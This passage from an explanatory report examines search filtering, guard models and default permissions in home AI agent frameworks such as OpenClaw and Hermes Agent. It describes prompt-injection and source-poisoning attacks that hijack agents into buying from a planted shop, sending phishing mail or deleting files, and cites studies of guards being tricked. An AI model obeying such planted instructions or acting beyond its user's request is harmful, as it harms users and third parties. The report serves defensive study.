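OpenClaw's table shows no way to choose websites for most of the 16 services. Seven have no filters listed: DuckDuckGo, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Ollama's web search, and the paid and free versions of Parallel. Most of the filters listed for the others concern things like language, country or date. Tavily and Firecrawl have filters, but only through their own separate tools. The table shows control over sites only for Perplexity, DeepSeek and the search that OpenAI hosts for its Codex agent.

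Even with these three, the user may not control the filter. OpenClaw documents a `domain_filter` that accepts a list of sites to allow or block and works only with Perplexity. It is a parameter of the search call, like the query itself, so the model fills it in. A well-behaved model will follow a user's instruction to search only five medical sites, but it might not after reading a page full of hidden instructions. DeepSeek's site filter has the same weakness because it consists of operators in the query.

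The most complete site control on the page is for OpenAI's hosted search. The user lists permitted sites under `allowedDomains` in the configuration file, where a search call cannot change them. When an agent uses this search natively, the list limits both the results and the pages that OpenClaw fetches. If the hosted search is unavailable, OpenClaw blocks the automatic switch to another service, which would ignore the list.

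The list has no effect on turns that use another managed search service. Suppose the supplement buyer sets up an OpenAI model with a list of trusted health sites, then switches to a local Qwen model that searches with Brave. The list is still in the configuration file, but the agent now searches the whole web.

A user with an OpenAI sign-in can partly work around this by selecting Codex search for any model, including a local one. OpenClaw then applies the same list to searches, but it documents the matching limit on page fetching only for turns where the hosted search is native. The local user also has to send every search query to OpenAI, so someone who chose a local model for privacy loses much of that benefit.

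OpenClaw's table leaves out some filters as well. Its row for DuckDuckGo is blank, but OpenClaw's *DuckDuckGo search* describes a SafeSearch setting, which filters adult content and is on "moderate" by default. A user, such as a parent, can set it to strict, but the model can override that choice on any query because SafeSearch is also a parameter of the search call.

### How Hermes Agent differs

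A new installation of Hermes Agent, developed by Nous Research, can search the web immediately without any accounts, according to the company's *Web Search & Extract*. It rotates requests among the free services of Exa, Parallel, Firecrawl and Keenable, and moves to the next service if one refuses a request or limits its rate. This makes the filtering harder to trace, because two searches a minute apart can go through different companies' indexes and filters, and the user may not have heard of any of these companies.

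If a service that the user chose fails, Hermes retries that one call with the same four companies and notes in the result which company answered. OpenClaw instead reports an error when a service selected by name fails. Hermes turns on both the rotation and the backup by default, but users can switch them off. The backup helps users get an answer, but someone who picked a search service for its filters may get results without them.

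OpenClaw normally downloads web pages to the user's machine, whereas Hermes gets their text through an outside company such as Firecrawl, Exa or Tavily. That company sees each page before the model does, so it could scan for hidden instructions or refuse known scam sites on behalf of all its users. This could restore a little of the central protection a user loses by leaving a hosted assistant for a local agent. But it also reduces the user's privacy, because the company learns which pages the agent reads as well as what it searches for. Nous Research limits this by sending no user identifiers with the free requests, which also makes it harder for the companies to recognise a user whose agent has gone wrong.

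Hermes has a website blocklist and a setting that permits private addresses, much like OpenClaw's. It shows lists of allowed or excluded domains for only one search service, xAI's Grok. Each list can have at most five entries, and the two kinds can't be used together. In an unusual warning, Nous Research says that Grok is a language model that chooses the addresses and writes the titles itself, so an attacker who influences a query could get it to return addresses of the attacker's choosing. Nous Research advises validating the addresses before fetching them, but leaves this to the user.

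### What the search services filter by default

The search companies offer more controls than the frameworks pass on. In the table below, the entries for Perplexity, DuckDuckGo, Ollama and SearXNG come mainly from the frameworks' documentation. SearXNG is free software that combines results from more than 70 search engines, and users can run it at home.

| Service | Adult or unsafe results | Choosing websites |
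|---|---|---|
| Brave | Filter on "moderate" by default | Custom rules can boost or demote sites; OpenClaw lists no setting for them |
| Tavily | Filter off by default, and unavailable in the two fastest modes | Lists of sites to include or exclude |
| Exa | Filter off by default | Up to 1,200 entries to include and 1,200 to exclude; OpenClaw lists no setting for them |
| Perplexity | No setting in OpenClaw | Up to 20 sites, all allowed or all blocked |
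| DuckDuckGo | Filter on "moderate" by default in OpenClaw | No setting in OpenClaw |
| Ollama | No setting in OpenClaw | No setting in OpenClaw |
| SearXNG, run at home | Depends on the engines behind it and the owner's settings | OpenClaw lists only categories and language |

Brave's web search was developed around human users, and it filters explicit content unless the customer turns the filter off. Tavily and Exa sell search to developers and leave the filter off unless the customer turns it on. Developers building a product can be expected to read the manual and choose a setting, but a home user who pastes a key into OpenClaw gets defaults meant for developers without having made that choice.

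Even at the "moderate" level, links to adult content may still appear, though adult images do not appear in the main results, according to *Safe Search*, a help page for Brave's consumer website. Parents can force the stricter mode for a whole household by changing how their network looks up the address of Brave's search site. But Brave tells them not to make this change for the site's subdomains, and its API, the version for software, runs on one of those. An agent using the API would therefore not get the strict results that a child's browser would get on the same network.

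Brave also publishes the most detail about malicious pages. It checks results against constantly updated lists of phishing and malware sites, and it scans for child sexual abuse material with its own tools and through an outside company. These protections are on by default, and a local agent that searches with Brave gets them just as any other customer does. They are probably the closest thing a home user has to a provider-side safeguard.

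Each tool matches addresses in its own way, so a site list copied from one tool to another can leave a gap without any error message. In Tavily, excluding "example.com" also excludes every subdomain, such as "shop.example.com". In OpenClaw's fetch tool, a wildcard entry blocks the subdomains but not the main site, which the user has to add separately. OpenClaw's blocklist is part of the fetch tool, and a separate browser tool handles pages that need a login or run a lot of code. A user who wants to keep the agent off a site entirely has to check both tools.

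### What the companies' terms leave to the customer

A search company that filters malware has not promised that the results are safe. The terms of Brave and Tavily make this explicit.

| | Brave | Tavily |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Developing and running the customer's own applications | The customer's business purposes only |
| Accuracy of results | No warranty | No warranty; the customer alone must vet them |
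| Harm to a person | Excludes indirect and consequential damages | Excludes personal injury by name |
| Limit on what the company would pay | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 3 months |

Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) also disclaim any guarantee that results are free of harmful code, although the company works to remove it. They state that Brave's AI-generated answers are not meant for medical advice. The terms make the customer responsible for everything that users of its application do, and require it to monitor them. These clauses assume that there is a business between Brave and the public, but with a local agent the customer and the user are the same person, who has in effect agreed to monitor themselves.

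Tavily goes further by making its customers "solely responsible for vetting, evaluating, and using the output". It allows only business use, but Hermes lets anyone select Tavily without opening an account. The supplement buyer is therefore using Tavily for a purpose its terms don't cover, with no indication of this in the menu.

The limits on payment matter most for free users, because under either company's terms the limit is zero for someone who has paid nothing in the past year. Courts in some countries might not enforce these clauses against a consumer, and both companies acknowledge that the law may override them. Under the terms, though, neither company promises to keep out dangerous pages or to return accurate ones, so both risks stay with the customer.

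### Whether anyone judges reliability

Every protection described so far would let the false dosage page through. The page is legal, contains no malware and shows nothing explicit. It doesn't imitate a bank, so a phishing list wouldn't include it. The hidden line about the shop might get the page caught, but without that line, the false dosage would be the only thing wrong with it.

Security filtering looks for pages that attack the reader or break the law. Companies can do it centrally because the criteria are fairly stable and a page that is dangerous for one reader is dangerous for nearly all. Judging reliability means asking whether a claim is true, or at least whether its source has a good record on the subject. A source's reliability varies by topic. A manufacturer's website may be the best source for a product's ingredients but a poor one for how much to take.

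Search engines make a rough judgement of this kind when they decide what to index and how to rank it. Brave indexes over 20 billion of the more than 100 billion addresses it knows of. It admits pages that real people visit, pages that several others in the index link to, and pages from selected feeds. These rules keep out a lot of junk, but they measure attention, so a popular supplement blog that gives bad advice can still meet them.

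Beyond that, the companies leave filtering to their customers. Exa's marketing page *What search APIs support exclude-domain lists to filter out low-quality content farms?* (2025) describes how sites built to attract search traffic can confuse AI models, and proposes that customers keep their own list of such sites and send it with each search. Exa could compile such a list once for everyone, and it is far better placed to do so than a household that sees a few dozen results a week.

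When search companies do add protection for agents, it tends to be against security threats. Rotem Weiss announced a partnership between Tavily and Pillar Security aimed at malicious commands hidden in retrieved data. Paying businesses get stronger controls of the same kind. Google Cloud lets customers of its enterprise search block sites above a chosen level of phishing risk and exclude up to 2,000 domains by default, though it too leaves the customer to write the list.

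In practice, the model does most of the filtering. It reads a handful of search snippets, picks the pages that look useful and selects which number to repeat. Its training may have given it some ability to recognize trustworthy sites, and larger models generally contain more information about the subject. Of the parties involved, only the user has committed to checking the model's choice, by accepting the terms.

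### What bad sources do to an agent

Experiments suggest that models are poor at filtering sources when someone deliberately plants a false one. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 300 test cases in which an agent searches the web for an ordinary user and an unreliable page appears among the results. The researchers inserted the page into the results during the test, so they did not have to publish harmful material on the real web. The cases cover five kinds of risk, including misinformation and prompt injection.

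The tests covered 15 models, eight of them open, in three types of agent. The simplest type runs a search and answers from the results. The second lets the model decide when to search, and the third carries out longer research. The worst result came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small closed model, in the simplest type of agent, where the unreliable page had its intended effect in 90.5% of cases. That model is now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. But home users' models are often small too, and a basic local agent works much like the simplest type.

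The researchers also tried reminding the model that search results may be unreliable, but this helped only a little. Reflection's short policy against prompt injection worked much better. One likely reason is that a model can follow "ignore instructions in web pages" without knowing anything about the topic. To follow "ignore false pages", it has to know which pages are false, and it searched because it didn't know the answer.

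Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, tested a simpler attack in which an imagined company publishes false pages to mislead a competitor's research agent. In controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned exactly the answer the attacker wanted. When the researchers mixed the false pages into more than 100,000 clean documents, the attack still worked on nearly one query in four. The second figure is a better guide to the open web because it includes the difficulty of getting a false page noticed. Good search ranking would lower it further, but ranking helps less on obscure questions, such as the dose of a little-known supplement, where few good pages compete with the false one.

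Retrieved pages can also weaken a model's other safeguards, even when nobody has planned an attack. *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models with no outside sources, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web. As access widened, the models refused fewer harmful requests, and their answers became more biased and more harmful. The comparison included "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. Models with normal safety training often behaved worse with retrieval than uncensored ones did without it.

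The effect remained when retrieval was accurate and when the researchers added safety instructions to the prompt. Outside text in the context seems to be enough to change how a model responds. If so, a list of reputable sites would protect the supplement buyer from a false dose but do less to preserve the model's refusals. The finding also limits what a home user can infer from a releaser's safety tests, because most of those tests measure the model alone, while the user runs it with a search tool. Reflection's own test found only a slight drop in refusals with web search on, so the size of the effect probably depends on the model and its training.

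### The objection that filtering is censorship

If a search company removed every page it considered unreliable, it would be deciding for all its users what counts as true. Many people run models at home to avoid having a company make that kind of decision for them. Medical advice changes and experts disagree, so a filter that enforced the current consensus would hide some of the people who turn out to be right. Users could not know what they had missed. Brave already considers requests from people anywhere in the world to remove results about them, and a person whose agent searches for a removed page sees only other results.

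Central filters could also favour large publishers. The easiest way to reduce bad information is to trust well-known sites, and Brave's rules for its index already reward pages that have visitors and links, which a small clinic's new website lacks even if it is accurate. Short lists make the problem worse, because someone who can name only 20 sites for Perplexity, or five for Grok in Hermes, will mostly name famous ones.

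The objection is weak against filters for malware or child abuse material, which hardly any user wants to receive, but much stronger against a hidden, compulsory filter for reliability. Search without a reliability filter still isn't neutral, because an agent that reads five results out of billions depends on a ranking that some company designed. People who sell supplements work hard to reach the top of that ranking, and without any check on quality, those who are best at raising their rank have the advantage.

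Filters that users choose avoid much of the problem. Brave supports Goggles, which are sets of rules for re-ranking search results. Customers can write their own or give the web address of an existing one, and they can combine several. A poison control centre could publish a set for questions about medicines, and a patients' group that distrusts official advice could publish a different one. Ad blockers have worked this way for years, using lists that volunteers maintain and millions of people subscribe to. With user-chosen filters, the company that runs the index doesn't have to decide whom to trust, and users can read the rules and drop a list they dislike.

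The rules can also be less strict than a ban. Tavily has a "prefer" mode that favours a customer's chosen sites but still searches the rest of the web. A small clinic's page could then appear if it was a good match, but so could the false dosage page. A user might reasonably want a strict list for questions about health or money and a preference for everything else.

Filters that users choose also have weaknesses. Somebody has to maintain the lists, and an attacker who gets a site onto a popular one reaches everyone who uses it. People can pick lists that favor views they already hold. Many will never pick a list, so whoever sets the default still has a great deal of influence.

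For now, the frameworks are the main obstacle. OpenClaw's documented search settings don't include Goggles or Exa's long site lists, so a user who wants them has to find or build another connection to the search service. OpenClaw users already choose a search service when they set up web access. The same step could let them choose whose list of sources to apply, show who maintains each list, and offer "none" as an option.

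## Who moderates content when everything runs on the user's machine

Content moderation checks text, whether the user's request, a fetched page or the model's answer, and blocks or changes anything that breaks a policy. A list of trusted sites controls which pages reach an agent but doesn't check their contents. On a home computer, moderation happens only if somebody installs a guard model and connects it to the agent.

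### How a guard model works

A guard model takes in a policy and a piece of text and returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score. It doesn't block anything itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers decide whether and how to use the result. The agent framework, or a plugin for it, has to turn the label into an action, such as refusing, asking the user or writing to a log.

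Traditional classifiers learn a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy as input along with each text, so the user can change the rules by editing the policy.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small guard that turns moderation into a yes/no question. The program sends it some context, a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" and the text to judge. The model computes a raw value for each of the two possible answers, and a standard formula converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

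score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Whoever sets up the guard then chooses the threshold above which it blocks text. A threshold of 0.5 catches more harmful text than one of 0.9, but it also blocks more harmless text.

This flexibility gives the user more to do. gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so the developers of a rival guard had to write one before they could test the model (*AprielGuard*, 2025). A home user also has to write a policy or find one.

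### Where a guard can sit and what it misses there

A guard can check the user's request before the agent does anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a model that works only at this point. Checking early takes little compute and prevents harmful tool calls, but the supplement buyer's harmless request would pass, and the false page with its hidden line reaches the agent only after that check.

A guard can also scan each retrieved page, which would be the best place to catch the hidden line. But most guards check for things like violence, hate or sexual content, and "buy from this shop" is none of these. The wrong dose is just as hard to catch, because the guard would need the correct dose for comparison. Meta makes a much smaller model for detecting prompt injections, Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters.

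Scanning web pages also exposes the guard to attack, because it is a language model too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of whether a user's message can make the model output "access granted" against its standing instructions. The smaller guard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model it came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting and considers such resistance less important for a guard that only a company's own systems use, but a guard that scans web pages constantly receives text from strangers.

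The last place for a check is just before the agent shows its answer or carries out an action. Checking at this point is difficult because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, give the example of an agent that pays the right amount to the right vendor when the user only wanted the invoice reviewed. An order from the unknown shop would look just as normal unless the guard could trace the choice of shop back to the web page.

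Jiao and Anderson tested three open guards on pairs of agent records with identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, and in one record the missing information made the call unsafe. The guards did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe record, but they did much better when the records differed in openly harmful content.

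Large general-purpose models also often misjudge single actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests how well models judge proposed computer actions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview performed best, with 79.9% accuracy.

### Which open guards exist and how accurate they are

Two sets of tests show how much a guard's accuracy depends on what it judges. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts, many of them toxic text from the web. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, ran OpenClaw with four different models on tasks that tend to lead agents into harm, then gave each guard the full records, including tool calls and their results.

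| Guard model | Parameters | Policy | Languages | Harmful prompts caught | Unsafe OpenClaw runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | The user supplies it | 14 tested, in chat only | 25% (20 billion) | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 14 fixed categories | Several, but weaker outside English | 33% | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 or 8 billion | Fixed categories | 8 | Not tested | 0.5% to 7% (8 billion) |
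| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Nine fixed categories, one of them for jailbreaks | 119 | 84% (4 billion) | 1% to 4% (4 and 8 billion) |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Four fixed categories | English | 45% (2 billion) | Not tested |
| AgentDoG | 4, 7 or 8 billion | Built to judge whole agent runs | Tested in English | Not tested | 55% to 82% (7 and 8 billion) |

Qwen3Guard caught more harmful prompts than any other guard in the first test, but it caught almost no unsafe agent runs in the second. A household that chose it for its results on harmful prompts would have very little protection against a hijacked agent.

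Training guard models on agent records helps a great deal. Feng and colleagues retrained versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard this way, and the retrained guards caught 80% to 93% of the unsafe runs. But judging from the published scores, they also flagged 14% to 19% of the safe runs when OpenClaw used a Qwen model, and 38% to 47% when it used GPT-5.5. Those rates come from only a few dozen safe runs, and the tasks were designed to cause trouble, so the guards would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

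Scores for prompts also vary with the test. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an average F1 score of 90.0 on English prompts, using whichever of the guard's two modes did better on each test. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Harsh and colleagues gave the middle-sized version 75.6. The gap is wider for gpt-oss-safeguard's smaller model, which scored 79.9 in OpenAI's own test on chatbot queries and 38.0 in the test by Harsh and colleagues, perhaps partly because its results depend on the policy testers give it.

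How well a guard model works can also depend on the language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) tested guards on classifying answers, and Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66.4 in English but 46.8 in Arabic. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored close to 79 in both.

Several releases from 2026 try to fix these weaknesses. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and Mistral is still working on its coverage of languages and long documents. PolicyLM is smaller, at 1.7 billion, and scores a text against several categories of a written policy at once (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026). Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a similar open model that answers many policy questions with roughly the computation needed for one. In November, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduced a multilingual guard for answers.

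Ant Group built a family of guard models specifically for agents, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them in 133 languages. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the largest reaches an F1 score of 91.3 on attacks from public agent tests. However, the researchers gave the guard only the malicious text, without its surroundings. Finding one hidden line in a long web page is harder. These guards also judge a single message at a time, so they can't detect harms that only become visible over several steps.

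A more unusual approach is to measure the activity inside a model instead of relying on a guard's written verdict. Jiao and Anderson trained a small classifier on the internal states of an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over six agent tests, it scored 86.2 on a version of F1 that weighs safe and unsafe runs equally, compared with 62.3 for AgentDoG. On kinds of tests missing from its training, it scored 65.7 against AgentDoG's 61.1, so unfamiliar attacks remain a problem. The method needs access to a model's weights, which home users of open models already have.

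### Which programs turn a filter on by default

None of the five programs in the table below appears to moderate a local model's requests and answers by default. The table is current as of early December 2026, based on OpenClaw's documentation from 12 October and Hermes Agent's from June.

| Program | Moderation by default | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | None documented | A guard model, run as a second model |
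| LM Studio | None documented | A guard model, run as a second model |
| Ollama | None | Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, as separate downloads |
| OpenClaw | None for local models | Plugins, mostly from outside developers |
| Hermes Agent | None documented | A guard model, if the user builds the connection |

A guard model can protect an agent only if other software sends it each message and acts on the reply. A user who installs Ollama's copy of Llama Guard 3 can paste in a sentence and get back "unsafe" with a category code, but installing the model doesn't connect it to an agent. Koog, a toolkit for building agents, offers that connection as an option and can use Llama Guard 3 through Ollama to check what goes into and comes out of tools. However, Koog is meant for programmers rather than people who install a finished agent.

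Nous Research's *Security* describes eight layers of protection in Hermes Agent. They cover matters such as who can talk to the agent and which commands need approval. One layer scans text, but it looks for prompt injections in project files, not for harmful content.

OpenClaw users have more choice because they can install moderation plugins. One, guardrail-bridge, checks messages against a blacklist or sends them to an outside moderation company. Another, ClawGuard, asks a language model to rate the risk of each tool call before it runs, according to its page on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw add-ons. ClawGuard stops risky calls only if the user has turned on blocking. It can use any model in the user's set-up, including a local one. If that model also runs the agent, a trick that works on the agent may also work on the risk check.

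Other plugins send text off the user's machine, which gives up the privacy many people want from a local model. One by the developer it-huset scans what a separate search agent passes to the main agent, which is the right place to catch the hidden line, but by default it sends that text to a hosted Claude model. ClawHub's *Phy Content Safety Guard* checks outgoing messages through a Google service. If the user hasn't entered a key for that service, the plugin logs an error and lets every message through, so a user who never reads the log could believe the filter is working.

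Local software can moderate content by default, as Windows does. Microsoft's tools that let apps use AI models on the user's computer filter potentially harmful requests and answers, and app developers can adjust how strict the filter is. Microsoft controls both the model and the way apps reach it, whereas OpenClaw has to work with almost any model on almost any computer. But OpenClaw's guided installation already checks a computer's memory before it recommends a model, then confirms that the model can make a real tool call. It could use the same information to offer a guard that the computer can run.

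### How many blocks would be mistakes

Harmful requests are probably rare in most homes, so most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will be harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, there are 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. The number of correct blocks is 100 times the detection rate, and the number of mistaken blocks is 9,900 times the false-alarm rate.

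The rates for Qwen3Guard are calculated from Harsh and colleagues' published results. The guard has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harm depends on context. If the program blocks controversial text, the guard catches 84% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 46% of harmless ones. If the program allows it, those rates fall to 47% and about 7%. The last two rows of the table use invented rates for a better guard.

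| Guard and setting | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, blocking controversial text | 84 | 4,554 | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard, allowing controversial text | 47 | 682 | 94% |
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 52% |

The false-alarm rates in the Qwen3Guard rows are almost certainly higher than an ordinary household would see, because all the harmless prompts in that test came from a collection of text prone to toxic language, which is much harder to classify than a question about vitamins. The estimates for some other guards are also less certain, because the study's charts and main table disagree. For Llama Guard 4, the table implies a false-alarm rate of about 11% and the chart about 27%.

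The proportion of blocks that are correct depends as much on the share of requests that are harmful as on the guard itself. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the guard with a 2% false alarm rate blocks 9 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones in every 10,000. For someone who makes 30 requests a day, that is about four mistaken blocks a week and one correct block every five or six weeks.

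An agent also needs more checks than a chatbot. If the supplement buyer's guard checks the request, five web pages and the answer, a harmless task has to pass seven checks. With a 2% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, about 13% of harmless tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once. Real errors tend to cluster around the same subjects, which would lower the figure.

Simple word filters have blocked harmless text for decades. Ponak and colleagues report that in 1996 people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL because a profanity filter detected an obscenity within the town's name. A blacklist in guardrail-bridge could make the same mistake if it matches parts of words.

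If the guard wrongly flags an action, blocking it ends the task, while asking the user takes a few seconds. A household could therefore set the guard to ask about most flagged actions and automatically block only a few serious ones, such as sending saved personal details to a new website.

### What a second model costs in memory and time

A guard has to fit in memory alongside the agent's main model. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4-bit precision, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in NVIDIA's guide takes about 13.5 GB, which leaves about 10 GB on a 24 GB graphics card for the guard, the conversation, the pages the agent has fetched and everything else.

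A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 GB at the same precision and would usually fit. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard would not, because it is meant for cards with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, which cites the model card. The user would have to run the guard on the slower main processor, load the two models in turn or choose a smaller main model. Choosing a smaller main model could leave the user worse off, because weaker models are often easier to hijack.

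The delay is a smaller problem. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 215 milliseconds to judge an agent record, because it writes out a short verdict word by word. AgentDoG, which writes a much shorter verdict, took 53 milliseconds. At those speeds, seven checks would add between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds to the supplement task. Home computers are likely to be slower, but the user already has to wait while the agent reads five web pages.

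Guards that reason at length before answering are slower. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it often uses a small, fast classifier to pick out the texts that need a closer look. The same arrangement could work at home. With the 2% false-alarm guard and 1% harmful requests, only 288 of the 10,000 requests would need a second, slower check, which could also clear many of the false alarms.

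### Whom a filter protects when its owner can switch it off

Whether a filter is useful when its owner can easily disable it depends on whom it is supposed to protect.

An adult who lives alone has little reason to accept a filter on legal material they have chosen to read, and even less when its fixed policy imposes somebody else's rules. *Qwen3Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among the guard's categories. Someone who runs a model at home to avoid a company's restrictions probably wouldn't want that category blocked. The guard's output includes the category a text falls into, so a program can ignore that one, but somebody has to know to set it up that way.

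The same adult does want protection from a hijacked agent or an accidental purchase, and would leave a filter on for that. But most guards are worst at catching such unsafe actions and best at catching openly harmful content, which this person may not want blocked.

When a child shares the computer, the safeguards protect someone other than the owner. A parent can install a guard and keep the administrator password, and a policy-based model can apply a rule about age. Mistral's examples include the question "Is this image safe to show to a minor?" Some of the most serious subjects are among the easiest for guards to recognise. Harsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 98% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, although gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 61%. A child who can install software could still download another model and run it without the guard.

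A block is also a poor response to a child in distress. A hosted provider can do more. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Somebody would have to build such responses into a home agent, because the usual plugin offers only a refusal or a log entry. A vulnerable adult who owns the computer is harder to protect than a child, because they may turn the guard off when they need it most. Letting a trusted friend hold the password would help, but the adult would have to agree in advance.

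A guard on the user's machine protects people outside the home when the owner means no harm. If a web page tricks an agent into sending phishing emails to everyone in the user's address book, both the user and the recipients want the guard to stop it. Checking outgoing messages protects the recipients, even though they have no say in how the computer is set up.

A malicious owner will remove the guard. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A hosted provider can detect and report such use, but a guard on the offender's own computer can't once the offender has deleted it. Making the guard more accurate would not help these victims, who have to rely on protections that the owner doesn't control.

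## What agent frameworks restrict by default and what they disclaim

A guard model only produces a verdict. The agent framework controls whether the agent can run a command, click a button or send a message, so it can still prevent harm after a web page has fooled the model. The framework's default settings matter a lot for home users, because someone who has followed a guide and got an agent working has little reason to open the security settings afterwards.

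### Advice to the model and limits in code

Frameworks restrain a model in two ways, and the first is to give it advice. *Security Patterns*, by digitalknk, recommends adding rules to an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions, such as to treat web pages and PDFs as untrusted and never reveal secrets. The model reads these rules along with everything else, and a clever attack can still lead it to break them.

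A framework can instead enforce the limit in ordinary code, which runs after the model issues a tool call and works the same whatever the model has read. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a read-only session leaves out OpenClaw's own tools for writing and editing files and refuses to run commands. A hijacked model can still issue a command, but it won't run. In its May 2026 security guide, OpenClaw calls instructions to the model "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to code, which operators can switch off.

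| Control in OpenClaw | Advice or code | In a new installation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels around web pages and other outside text | Advice | On (September 2026) |
| Removal of forged role markers | Code | On (September 2026) |
| Refusal to fetch private network addresses | Code | On (May 2026) |
| Approval before a command runs | Code | Off (November 2026) |
| Sandbox for commands and files | Code | Off (September 2026) |
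| Saved transcripts | Neither, only a record | On (May 2026) |

The labels show the model where a fetched page begins and ends and identify its source as external. Removing forged role markers is more reliable because they never reach the model. OpenClaw removes forged markers for the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss families. This only stops attacks that use such markers, so it doesn't stop the hidden line on the supplement page, which is in plain English and contains no role markers.

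Transcripts can help a household work out what its agent bought and why. OpenClaw saves them as files on the user's disk, where any program that can read the disk can read them. That includes an agent with full command access, so a hijacked agent could read old conversations or change the record of what it did.

A user can tighten these defaults by pasting in the May guide's ready-made configuration, which blocks commands, file tools and scheduled tasks. The user can then loosen it one tool at a time.

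### What a new OpenClaw agent may do

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September 2026, assumes that each Gateway has one trusted operator, or a group of people who trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. OpenClaw does not support sharing a Gateway among people who might work against each other, and advises them to run separate ones, ideally under separate accounts on the computer. A parent who wants a child's agent to have fewer powers therefore has to set up more than a second chat window.

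In its November 2026 security overview, OpenClaw calls its defaults "conservative" and tells users who keep them that they are "in good shape". Most of the defaults it lists concern who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and only approved groups can use the agent.

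These defaults don't cover web pages, which the agent fetches itself. The maintainers know this, and in their trust model they tell users to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage. Yet they also confirm there that the agent can run commands on the user's computer without approval, which they call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". These commands can do almost anything the user's account can, such as deleting photos or sending a file of passwords to a stranger.

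OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of late November 2026, describes five modes for commands:

- `deny` blocks every command.
- `allowlist` runs only the commands on a list.
- `ask` runs listed commands and asks the user about the rest.
- `auto` sends unlisted commands to a reviewing model, which can allow one, refuse it or ask the user.
- `full` runs commands without asking.

The default for commands on the user's own machine is `full`. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation described running without approval as "now the default", which suggests that an earlier version was stricter. In May, the project's trust page still described OpenClaw as denying unlisted commands by default and asking the user about them, but the documentation packaged with version 2026.5.7, from the same month, gave running without approval as the default. Anyone who relied on the trust page would have thought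 their computer was better protected than it was.

Two tests by Parvez Mohammed in autumn 2026 fit the documentation. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) reports that the settings screen in the first test showed "Default (Full Access)". The second test used a small Qwen model running through Ollama on a Mac mini. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its work folder but refused one request to create a file there. Since the agent could delete files outside the folder, the refusal probably came from the model rather than from a limit in the code.

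Approvals are fairly strict once a user turns them on. OpenClaw ties each one to the exact command and the folder it runs in, and blocks the command if a script it uses changes after approval but before it runs. If nobody can answer a prompt, OpenClaw refuses by default. But it can't determine everything a program will do, so a user can approve a harmless-looking command that does something harmful.

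Command approvals also don't cover everything an agent does. The supplement buyer's agent orders by clicking in a browser, so even if the buyer had set OpenClaw to ask about every command, it could still order a bottle from the wrong shop without showing a prompt. Hermes Agent has a control that applies more directly to purchases. As of November 2026, it asks before it fills in a payment card from its saved credentials, and Nous Research keeps that prompt even when the user has turned off all other approvals.

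### What the sandbox would change

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenClaw's July 2026 guide and its September *Configuration — agent sandboxing* both describe sandboxing as off by default.

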